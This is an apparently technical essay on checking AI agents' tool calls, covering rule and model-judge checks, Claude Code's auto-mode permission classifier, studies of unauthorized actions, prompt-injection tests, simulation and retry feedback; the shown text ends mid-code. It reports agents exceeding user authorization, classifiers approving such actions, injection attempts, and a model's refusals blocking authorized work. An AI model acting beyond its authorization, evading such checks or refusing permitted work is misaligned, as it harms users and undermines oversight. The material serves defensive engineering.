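The seven-day rule is ambiguous about a flight that leaves exactly seven days from now. The `<=` in the code counts it as "within seven days", and the airline's lawyers can read that line and change it. A language-model judge, by contrast, could accept one customer's booking and refuse another's under the same rule.

Code is bad at checking rules that depend on what somebody meant. The τ-bench airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a cancellation, and customers can confirm in many ways. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticizes an earlier system whose airline rules searched messages for listed keywords, because a customer could easily use different words.

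The airline can avoid much of this problem by recording consent as data. Its application could show the customer the date, the fare limit and the payment method, then store the confirmation with those values. Code can then compare the call with the stored values and require a new confirmation if any of them differ.

Plain-language rules are easier to edit, but a new model can change the verdicts even when the rules stay the same. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that PolicyGuard, which has a language model check each call against the dialogue, got worse when its developers replaced that model. The extra model calls also take time. A reimplementation of PolicyGuard made simulated tasks take 74% longer on average. By comparison, *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a check based on fixed rules.

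Fixed rules make mistakes too. The AEGIS check blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that matched a suspicious pattern. These mistakes are repeatable, so a developer can find the pattern and add an exception. Developers can also reuse generated code. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a ToolGuard component for a visual agent builder, with one mode for generating guards and another for reusing the stored code.

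Some developers also prove that their rules meet a formal specification. *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One of its rules can ensure that a change happens at most once, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. Somebody still has to confirm that the specification matches the written policy.

I would use code for any rule that depends on amounts, dates or recorded facts, and a judge for the rest. Google's overview illustrates its plain-language rules with a $75 limit on automated refunds, but code could enforce that limit exactly and with very little compute.

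### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one of the largest deployed checks of whether the user has authorized an action. It originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August.

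Many calls never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow actions that only read data, and auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through two stages:

1. A language model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the first stage blocks the call, the model considers the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and makes the final decision.

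Checking in stages saves computation because most calls pass the first stage. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad call, and the results because they may contain hostile text.

However, the classifier, like AgentBouncer's language model, cannot trace a value to an earlier lookup, so it would be a poor substitute for the semantic check. Anthropic accepts this limitation because, in its tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorized actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer unauthorized actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

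Anthropic reported error rates on three sets of calls:

| Calls tested | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's authorization | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

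The second stage reconsiders only the calls that the first stage blocked, so it can remove false rejections but can also let through harmful calls that the first stage caught. The 0.4% is a fairly precise estimate for this group of users, but the 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of the 52 actions or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

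In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An earlier approval of a similar action could mislead the classifier in the same way. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

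### Comparison with human approval

A classifier that misses 17% of unauthorized actions would be a poor replacement for a careful reviewer, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that few users review carefully. By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

To test human review directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier:

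| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone. The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

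The study is good evidence that people stop reading frequent approval requests. It probably understates how well people protect their own systems, since the testers had no code or data of their own at risk. It also provides little evidence about a reviewer who sees one request a day, such as an airline supervisor approving a large refund.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A language model found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

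These figures measure how much harm was avoided, but not whether the agent completed its tasks. A classifier that blocks nearly every dangerous command could still stop the agent from finishing its work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, so independent tests deserve particular attention.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

An independent test in November 2026 produced much worse results on vague requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or canceling computing jobs. The tasks came from the benchmark in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately leaves some limits unstated. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files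 without saying to delete only their own.

Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized actions. Overall, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could tell authorized and unauthorized actions apart.

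The test was harsh, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. No checker could have known about those limits, though it could have asked. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to a particular component. They submitted the same actions again:

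| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before | After | Authorized actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures come from a rerun of the original check, and they differ from the original figures because verdicts can vary between runs. In three passes over the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16.

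Stronger models did not solve the problem. Codex's checker approved 77 of the 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's checker approved one of 24 forbidden actions, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Such refusals also raised the number of blocked actions from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorized actions.

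Tool results helped the judge only once the limits were clear. In a common test procedure with several models, the average miss rate was 58% without tool results and 62% with them. After the researchers stated the limits, it was 9% without tool results and 2% with them. Tool results matter because a command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the owner's name appears in an earlier lookup. A developer who worries about hostile text in those results could use fixed code to look up the owner and pass only that field to the judge. Anthropic has moved in this direction by giving its classifier facts such as whether a code repository is public.

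Codex also approved some actions that its checker had recognized as poorly authorized. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 it rated as medium risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A small effect may justify skipping the check, but it does not give the agent permission to delete somebody else's file.

Telling the agent its limits before it acted gave the best results. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product and stated the limits, no agent proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. The sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user's instructions often will not be. Still, the airline should state its gift-card rule in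 the agent's instructions as well as enforce it in code. If a customer's request leaves the limits of an irreversible action unclear, the agent should ask.

### Permissions and isolation

Hostile text in a document, web page or message can mislead any language model that reads it, including a judge. Withholding tool results reduces the risk to the judge, but the agent still reads them. Auto mode therefore also scans incoming results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

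An outside company hired by Anthropic made 720 attempts to misdirect the agent in this way, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But even without auto mode, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about such attacks, wants more independent confirmation. In separate tests, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

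The agent therefore also needs limits that apply regardless of any model's output. The airline can give the booking agent a login that can charge only the current customer's stored cards and cannot issue refunds. It can also run the agent on a machine with no access to payroll or other unrelated systems. Google Cloud describes access controls, rate limits and network security as essential alongside its judge. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

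## Trying calls in a simulation first

Suppose a customer with a seat to Boston on January 14 asks to fly on January 15 instead. The agent books a seat on the 15th in the right cabin with the right card, but doesn't cancel the original. The booking call passes the schema, semantic and rule checks, yet the customer now has two reservations and has paid for both. Calls that are fine on their own can also conflict. For example, a gift card with $200 on it can pay for either of two $140 tickets, but not both.

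These errors appear only in the combined effect of several calls, or in a call that the agent never makes. One way to find them early is to run the whole task with simulated tools and check the outcome before using the real ones. In *Gecko* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues built a simulator for this purpose, along with a procedure called GATS (grounding agent test-time scaling) that uses it to improve an agent's plan. They later added results for newer models.

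### One simulated attempt

Gecko doesn't need a copy of the real system. It starts from the tool specifications and the task, and language models make up the rest:

1. Fixed code runs a schema check on each call. A helper model then looks for values that don't fit the argument's description, such as "Seattle" for a country.
2. If the call passes, a model invents a plausible response in the tool's output format.
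3. A model updates a written record of the task's state. If the cart held three apples and the tool reports removing one, the record now lists two.
4. When the agent has finished, a judge model compares the record and the calls with a checklist, which a model wrote from the user's request and the organization's rules.
5. If the attempt falls short, the agent receives its earlier calls and a list of what went wrong, and tries again from a clean copy of the starting state.

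For the January booking, the record and checklist after the first attempt might look like this:

```
Reservations:  BOS January 14, active
               BOS January 15, active

Seat on January 15 booked        completed
Seat on January 14 canceled      failed
No other reservation changed     completed
```

The agent would learn that the old reservation is still active before it had charged anyone.

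The helper model in the first step checks less than SPARC's judges do. It compares the call with the specification, not with the conversation, so it could not detect that `gift_card_1001` was invented. Its instructions are to accept a value when in doubt and never to suggest a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this validator on calls that GPT-4o wrote for single-call tasks from BFCL. The validator accepted every correct call and caught every syntactic error with each of three helper models. It caught 71% of semantic errors with GPT-4o as the helper, 69% with GPT-4.1 nano and 63% with Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction to accept doubtful values probably explains why it rejected no correct calls, as well as many of the errors it missed.

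### From the simulated plan to the real tools

Once the judge approves an attempt, GATS puts the simulated calls and responses into the prompt of the agent that uses the real tools. That agent does the task from the beginning, using the simulated run as a guide. It is instructed to verify simulated values through its own calls, since the fare or the confirmation code may be fictional. If no attempt succeeds within three retries, the agent gets no simulated run and works as it would have without Gecko.

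GATS therefore never blocks a real call. If the agent departs from the approved plan, or copies an invented value from it, GATS would not stop the resulting booking. An airline that used GATS would still need its hook and its server checks.

The simulated record could drift further from reality with each turn of a conversation. CAMEL-AI's project page, *Gecko*, describes a correction in which the system copies the real tools' results into the record after each turn.

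The judge also makes mistakes. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, it recognized 91.3% of successful attempts and 87.5% of failed ones. With real tool results instead of simulated ones, it recognized 96.7% of both. GPT-4o completes 61% of these tasks without help. If the judge is equally accurate on GPT-4o's first attempts, then out of 100 it would approve about 56 good plans and 5 bad ones, and send back 34 bad plans and 5 good ones.

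### Results

GATS raised the overall score of every model that Zhang and colleagues tested it with. Four of them are in this table:

| Model | BFCL multi-turn, alone | With GATS | τ²-bench overall, alone | With GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 72.0% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 | 33.5% | 36.5% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 69.0% | 73.5% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 65.5% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

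The 11-point gain for GPT-4o is unusually large. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.4 points on τ²-bench, and its rise from 86% to 88% on the airline tasks amounts to four more successes in 200 runs, which could easily be chance.

GPT-4o's overall BFCL score, which includes single-turn tasks, rose from 76.9% to 84.6%. About a third of that rise came from the model more often making no call when no available tool was suitable.

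### What single-call checks miss

To find out which parts of Gecko matter, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the BFCL multi-turn tasks with GPT-4o:

| Version | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.0% | |
| Without argument validation | 70.5% | 1.5 |
| Without the record of the task's state | 68.0% | 4.0 |
| Without task-level feedback from the judge | 61.5% | 10.5 |
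| GPT-4o alone | 61.0% | 11.0 |

Argument validation, the only part that checks one call at a time, contributed 1.5 percentage points, or three of the 200 tasks. Without the judge's feedback, the simulation gave almost no benefit.

The mistakes that GATS repaired help explain this. The researchers examined 28 multi-turn tasks that the agent failed alone and completed with GATS. The original attempt had an incomplete plan in 16 of them, wrong arguments in 12 and the wrong tool in 9, and some attempts had more than one of these faults. A semantic check might have caught many of the wrong arguments and tools. But an incomplete plan, like the missing cancellation, gives the check no faulty call to inspect.

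Pre-call checks may be worth more than 1.5 points, because the experiment measured what validation adds to a system that already has a judge at the end. The judge can often detect a bad argument from its effect on the task. Gecko's validator also ignores the conversation, so a check like SPARC might add more.

The 10.5 points also need qualifying because they combine the value of the judge's feedback with the value of retrying. When Zhang and colleagues removed the judge, they replaced it with a rule that accepted any attempt containing a tool call, which removed most of the retries along with the feedback. Repeated attempts alone can provide some of the gain, since a majority vote among five attempts reached 66.0% on the same tasks.

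Adding only a single-call check is unlikely to greatly raise the share of multi-step tasks that the agent completes. Such a check is better suited to preventing particular harmful calls. Catching an unfinished task requires comparing the final state with the request, but this doesn't always require a simulation. The airline could compare the customer's real reservations with the request before the agent sends its last message, and the agent could then cancel the old seat. A simulation is worth running when the earlier calls would be hard to undo.

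### Costs

Zhang and colleagues compared GATS with other ways of using extra computation on a task. These included Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on a failed attempt and tries again, and Self-Refine, in which it criticizes and revises its own work. The researchers also tried putting all of Gecko's functions into one prompt.

| Method | BFCL multi-turn, GPT-4o | Tokens per task | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5-mini | Tokens per task |
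|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.0% | 30,200 | 57.0% | 80,300 |
| Gecko in one prompt | 58.0% | 61,600 | 53.5% | 111,200 |
| Reflexion | 63.5% | 36,100 | 60.0% | 102,900 |
| Self-Refine | 64.5% | 76,900 | 59.0% | 259,600 |
| Majority vote of five | 66.0% | 129,300 | 59.0% | 291,700 |
| GATS | 72.0% | 108,700 | 65.0% | 238,200 |

GATS had the best results in both tests but used three to four times as many tokens as the model alone. Reflexion was more efficient for a small improvement. On BFCL, it used about 2,400 extra tokens per task for each point gained, compared with about 7,100 for GATS. Self-Refine made 16 real tool calls per BFCL task and 24 per airline task, while GATS made seven or eight. Outside a benchmark, extra calls to an airline's tools might charge a customer's credit card.

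The researchers also varied the maximum number of retries, using GPT-4o on BFCL tasks that need only one call. Allowing up to three retries instead of none raised accuracy from 92.25% to 96.50%, with most of the gain coming from the first retry. Average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds, and average cost rose from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents. The extra cost works out at roughly 37 cents for each additional correct task, which is low for booking a flight but high for looking up the weather.

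### When the simulation is wrong

Gecko's simulated tools don't expose some errors. If the agent looks up something that isn't in the record, the response generator is instructed to invent realistic data instead of reporting that nothing was found. An agent that queried the nonexistent station `BOND-1` in the manufacturing system would probably get back convincing but invented failure records. When a call changes something, the generator is instructed to report success unless that would contradict an earlier response, so a simulated booking will usually succeed even if the real flight is full.

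The problem is worst when the tools depend on a database that the simulator can't see. The customer and flight records in τ²-bench are hidden, so Zhang and colleagues ran read-only tools against the benchmark's real database and used Gecko to simulate only the tools that change something. In this mixed mode, GATS raised GPT-5-mini's overall score from 65.3% to 71.8%. With every tool simulated, the score reached only 67.4%.

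An airline should use the mixed mode for the same reason. The agent would see the customer's actual cards and the current fares, and only bookings and cancellations would be simulated. But a real lookup cannot reflect a simulated change. If the agent cancels the January 14 seat in the simulation and then looks up the reservation to confirm, the real database will still show the seat as booked. The developer would have to apply the simulated changes to the lookup's result before the agent reads it.

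Language models are also bad at working out everything a call changes. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the exact state of a system and the tool's code, which is more than Gecko has, and asked for the tool's response and the new state. When the call should change nothing, the models got the state right at least 99% of the time on average. When it should change something, they got it right 10% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 wrote exactly the right response in 76% of the state-changing cases but produced the right state in 23%, so an agent that saw only the response would often have no sign of the error.

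That test is stricter than Gecko needs. One wrong field counted as a failure, even if it was a timestamp that no model could have predicted, and the models answered without extended reasoning. Gecko's judge only needs the record to be right about the items on the checklist, and its accuracy on BFCL suggests that the record usually was. The quality of the record still matters. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini instead of GPT-4o to keep the record, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.0%, the same as with no record. A change to a group booking, which may alter several passengers, seats and refunds at once, would be risky to simulate this way.

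Even a perfect simulation doesn't always help. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment to try moves in first. The agents did visual tasks, such as pushing boxes in a puzzle or controlling a robot arm. Most of the nine models did worse on average with the copy than without it, though the GPT-5 models were an exception. Some agents almost never used the copy, and others misread its results. Requiring agents to use it did not reliably help.

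GATS always runs the simulation instead of leaving that choice to the agent, and a separate judge, not the agent, turns the outcome into a list of unmet goals. This may be why GATS helped where the exact copies did not. Gecko was nearly useless without the judge's feedback, which fits this explanation. But the tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Holding back real effects

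Another approach is to let the agent work on the real task but delay the effects of its calls. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies file changes to a private copy, which the agent can read back, and holds outgoing messages and requests in a queue. The system also tracks which earlier results each step used. At the end, it checks the task as a whole, then either releases everything or discards it.

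The main example for Cordon is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is routine, and a filter that searches the message for the key could miss a reworded or encoded version. Cordon can stop the message because it records that the text came from the logs through the summary.

Unlike Gecko, Cordon actually runs commands inside the private copy, so it doesn't depend on a model's guess about what they do. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added data to an SSH configuration file, which controls remote logins. Cordon found the change in the copy and blocked it.

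Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect, and it stopped all 45 in time. Checks modeled on existing defenses, such as prompt guards and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. The researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's design addresses, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. Cordon did not seem to obstruct ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% on a subset of τ-bench with it and 87.5% without it. When a reviewer approved every flagged action, the average time for the risky workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

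A simpler version of this idea is already in use. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes coding workflows in which the agent can read from GitHub but can only queue its changes. After the agent exits, fixed rules check whether each kind of change is allowed, limit the number of changes (to three proposed code changes, for example), and remove secrets and unwanted links.

Holding everything back can leave the agent without information it needs. A queued booking returns no confirmation code, and the seat may sell while the request waits. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by running reversible outside actions at once, compensating for them if the task fails, and holding irreversible ones until the end. The airline could reserve the January 15 seat without payment, and delay the charge and the confirmation email until the agent has also arranged to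 cancel the old seat. Better still, it could give the agent a single `change_flight` tool that books the new seat and cancels the old one in one database transaction, so that neither change can happen without the other.

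## Telling the model what was wrong and letting it try again

After a check blocks a call, the middleware can tell the model why and let it write a new call. This often works, provided the model receives the reason.

### Getting the reason to the model

MCP used to be unclear about whether the model should see errors in its tool arguments. Under the June 2025 specification, servers were supposed to report "invalid arguments" as protocol errors, which the client software usually handles without showing them to the model, and "invalid input data" in a tool result, which the model reads. An argument containing a past date, for example, could fit either category.

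fredericbarthelet (2025), in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, described what this did to a flight-booking tool that refuses past dates. When a user gave only a day and a month, the coding tool Cursor typically sent a date in 2024. The server answered with a protocol error, and Cursor sent the same call three times, because the model had no way of knowing that the year was wrong.

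The proposal, SEP-1303, was to return every argument error as a tool result marked as an error. Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted it in the November specification and listed it among the minor changes. The current specification, from July 28, 2026, keeps the rule. Its sample error message rejects a departure date and gives the current date. The proposal includes no measurements, but a model can hardly correct a mistake it has no information about.

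The specification states only that clients "should" pass these errors to the model, so a developer still has to test whether the client does so by sending a bad call and looking for the error text in the model's next prompt. A check in the agent's own hook avoids this problem if the framework adds the hook's reason for blocking the call to the conversation as the call's result.

A server can also fail to pass on what went wrong. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a guide to the Python toolkit, warns against returning error text as an ordinary string, because the result then has no error flag and "No such payment method" looks like a successful answer. If a tool crashes, the toolkit reports to the model only that the call failed, since the details might expose the server's internals. To give the model a useful explanation, the developer has to raise the error deliberately, with text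 written for the model.

A good test for whether to show the model an error is whether it can do anything with the information, even if that is only telling the customer. The guide suggests showing the error if a smarter model could have avoided it, which is too narrow a test. The guide itself makes an exception for timeouts, which no model could avoid.

### Repair, explain, ask or stop

| Response | When it is right | Airline example |
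|---|---|---|
| Convert the value silently | The value has only one possible reading, and the conversion keeps its meaning | "December 11, 2026" becomes `2026-12-11` |
| Return the reason to the model | The context contains what the model needs to write a better call | `gift_card_1001` is not in the customer's profile |
| Ask the user | Only the user knows the answer or can give permission | The profile lists two gift cards |
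| Stop | No acceptable call would do what the user wants | The customer will pay for Friday's flight only with a gift card |

Middleware that treated the past date `2025-12-12` as a simple mistake about the year and silently changed it to 2026 would book the wrong day, because the customer asked for Friday and December 12, 2026 is a Saturday. The change would also hide an error that any date check can catch, since the new date would be valid.

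Even removing empty values can change what a call does. Serjbory, in *LangChain/LangGraph tool args validation middleware*, describes a component that can delete empty lists, empty objects and nulls from a call before validating it. This helps when a model fills in optional fields unnecessarily. But if a tool for editing reservations treats an empty list of companions as an instruction to remove them all, deleting the list cancels that instruction. The component writes the cleaned arguments back into the call, so the tool receives exactly the arguments that passed validation.

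When a tool call needs information that only the user has, the current Model Context Protocol specification lets the server ask for it. The server returns a result of type `input_required` with a short form. The client collects the user's answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. This suits choices such as which of two gift cards to use, because the model doesn't have to copy the answer into the call and can't replace it with a guess.

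### Writing the rejection message

A rejection message can include a suggested correction, but the correction has to come from the context. If an LLM judge misreads the profile and suggests `gift_card_4471`, the agent will probably give that value more weight than its own guess. To prevent this, the middleware can run the suggestion through the same checks as the call and drop it if it fails.

Approvals need more care, because telling the model that an approval code is required pushes it to supply one. In the Agentic AI Foundation's `transfer_funds` demonstration, the agent could copy the code from the user's prompt. If the context contains no code, the message should tell the agent to ask for approval, without showing what a valid code looks like. Identifiers need the same care, because a model told that `payment_id` must start with `gift_card_` can easily invent another ID with that prefix.

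For the past date, a poor message and a better one might be:

```
Poor:   Invalid params

Better: book_flight did not run, and nothing was charged.
        The date 2025-12-12 is in the past.
        Today is Tuesday, 2026-12-08. The customer asked for Friday.
        Work out the date again and send a new call.
```

For the unknown payment method:

```
Poor:   Payment method not found. Please update your wallet settings.

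Better: book_flight did not run, and nothing was charged.
        gift_card_1001 is not in this customer's profile.
        The profile lists credit_card_2210 and gift_card_4417.
        The customer asked to pay with a gift card.
        Send a new call with the gift card from the profile.
```

The better messages first state that the call had no effect, so the agent can try again without charging the customer twice. They then give the faulty value, the evidence against it and a step the agent can take with its own tools. A booking server that can't see the conversation could write only part of these messages, because it has access to today's date and the customer's cards but not to the customer's request for Friday or for a gift card.

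A refusal can itself reveal protected information, as Chinaei points out in *Causality Laundering* (2026).

### How much feedback helps

Without a message, agents often fail to notice that a call was wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument of an agent's first call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester, so that the call still passed the schema. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the share of failed tasks from 52% to 75%. When the altered call caused no error, agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks they had completed correctly without the change, most often because they never repeated the call with the right value. The seven models tested are now old, and newer ones may notice more.

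*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in models from 2024 and earlier. On four existing benchmarks, GPT-4o recovered from between 17% and 54% of its errors. It did better on the paper's own test, which planted an error in the previous step, scoring 79% for detecting errors, 86% for correcting the choice of tool and 80% for correcting the arguments.

Wrong tool choices were especially hard to notice, because a wrong tool called with valid arguments often returns a normal result. Semantic checks are most useful for these errors, since the rejection message warns the model when the tool's output would not.

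Critiques from a small model can help another small model considerably. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter critic, part of a family they call ToolRM (a different system from Agarwal and colleagues' *ToolRM*). A model of the same size without this training wrote calls for 823 tasks from the benchmark ACEBench, the critic commented on each, and the first model revised its answer. Accuracy was 11.4 percentage points higher than without a critic. A critic without the special training raised accuracy by about 9.4 points, so the training added only 2.0.

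Training cut the critic's average output from 3,211 to 1,111 tokens. Li and colleagues report that, on the same tasks, having the trained critic choose the best of several answers gained at most about 3 points. Explaining the mistake apparently helped more than generating extra candidates.

A better critique doesn't always produce a better correction. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied this with writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. A judge rated critiques written by larger models more highly, but these critiques brought little extra improvement when the model doing the revising stayed the same. Larger revising models improved more from the same critique. If this also holds for tool calls, it would be better to test rejection messages on the agent that will receive them than to have people or a judge rate them.

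#### Generic and specific messages

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of error messages. Xu and Wu replayed BFCL tasks, replaced one correct call with a failing one, and varied the error text. Five OpenAI models then continued from the same point, using only the tools in the task. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that ended in the right state.

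| What went wrong | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a useful step with the agent's tools | Cause and a step the agent can't take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Nonexistent resource | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Expired credentials | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
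| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

The text of the error message made almost no difference when the fault was visible in the call itself. These results probably understate the value of a specific message for the errors that semantic checks look for, because the researchers planted the faults, such as a resource called `missing_resource`, rather than using the agent's own mistakes. A model that takes "Friday" to mean December 18 may well give the same date again if it is told only that the operation failed.

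The content of the error message greatly affected recovery when the cause lay outside the call. In the expired-credentials test, one version of the message included a terminal command. The agents had no terminal to run it in, and many gave up even though they had a login tool. Recovery fell most for GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest generation tested, from 75% of trials when the message gave only the cause to 6% when it also included the command. Developers who can't edit a server's messages can remove such steps before the agent sees them. Xu and Wu had a small model do this with a short prompt, and average recovery on expired credentials rose from 45% to 82%.

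When a call hit a rate limit, agents did far better if they were told only that something had failed than if they were told the true cause. Agents told about the limit mostly stopped, while many of the others tried again. Retrying worked in this test because the repeated call always succeeded at once, but a real rate limit might have rejected it again.

The zeros for missing permission look bad only because logging in again would have fixed the problem. If the airline's rules forbid a booking, the airline wants the agent to stop. An error message about a firm rule should therefore state the rule and tell the agent to inform the customer, without suggesting a workaround.

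Other evidence favors more detailed feedback. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites a study in which separate validators checked an agent's proposed actions, a setup close to a pre-call check. When the feedback named acceptable alternatives, one model repaired 36 of 50 tasks, up from 14 without them. But the paper also cites a study of database queries in which raw error messages worked about as well as more elaborate feedback.

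### Where the message appears

The same words can affect a model differently depending on where they appear in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested this on open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using errors where the right response was to repeat the call, correct it or stop.

In the first study, when the error was left in the tool result, five of the six main models repeated a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases and corrected a fixable call in 2% to 80% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note added to the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

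However, removing the failed call made the models much less likely to stop after an error they couldn't fix. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of these errors when the error stayed in the tool result, but after only 2% when the failed call was removed and the note was added. Llama 3.1 8B had the same problem, and telling it not to call any tool again didn't help in any of 60 cases. Llama 3.3 70B stopped every time when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note came after it in a new user message.

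The researchers also inserted errors into recorded coding sessions and tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B on them. For each model, this arrangement raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points compared with leaving the error alone. The note included advice on what to do, which may explain part of the gain. But in the invented scenarios, 10 of 13 models did better when the advice came in the new message than when the same advice came in the tool result. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the failed call kept than with it removed, so a developer should test the arrangement on the model in use. The study didn't include any leading closed models.

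If the middleware puts its note in a user message, it should label the note clearly, because a rule check that searches user messages for the customer's consent could treat the note as the customer's own words. The middleware should also leave such notes out of the evidence it gives its judges.

Woo and colleagues' system had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of the explicit errors in one benchmark. A client with access to the exact kind of error scored 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool result. Middleware that has just blocked a call can also identify which check failed, so it can tell the model whether to correct the call or stop.

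If a check rejects a call, it is clear that the tool didn't run. After a timeout, however, a payment may already have gone through, and Woo and colleagues warn that repeating the call could duplicate the payment.

### The retry loop

A simple version of the loop looks like this:

```
in_a_row = 0
total = 0
rejected = set()

while True:
    reply = ask_model(conversation)
    add_to_conversation(reply)
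    if reply.calls is empty:
        return check_claims(reply, log)

    problems = {call.id: find_problem(call, conversation)
                for call in reply.calls}

    if no call has a problem:
        for call in reply.calls:
            add_result(call.id, run(call))
        in_a_row = 0
        continue

    stuck = False
    for call in reply.calls:                  # answer every call
        problem = problems[call.id]
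        if problem is None:
            add_error(call.id, "Not run because of a problem with "
                               "another call. Send it again if needed.")
        else:
            add_error(call.id, explain(problem))
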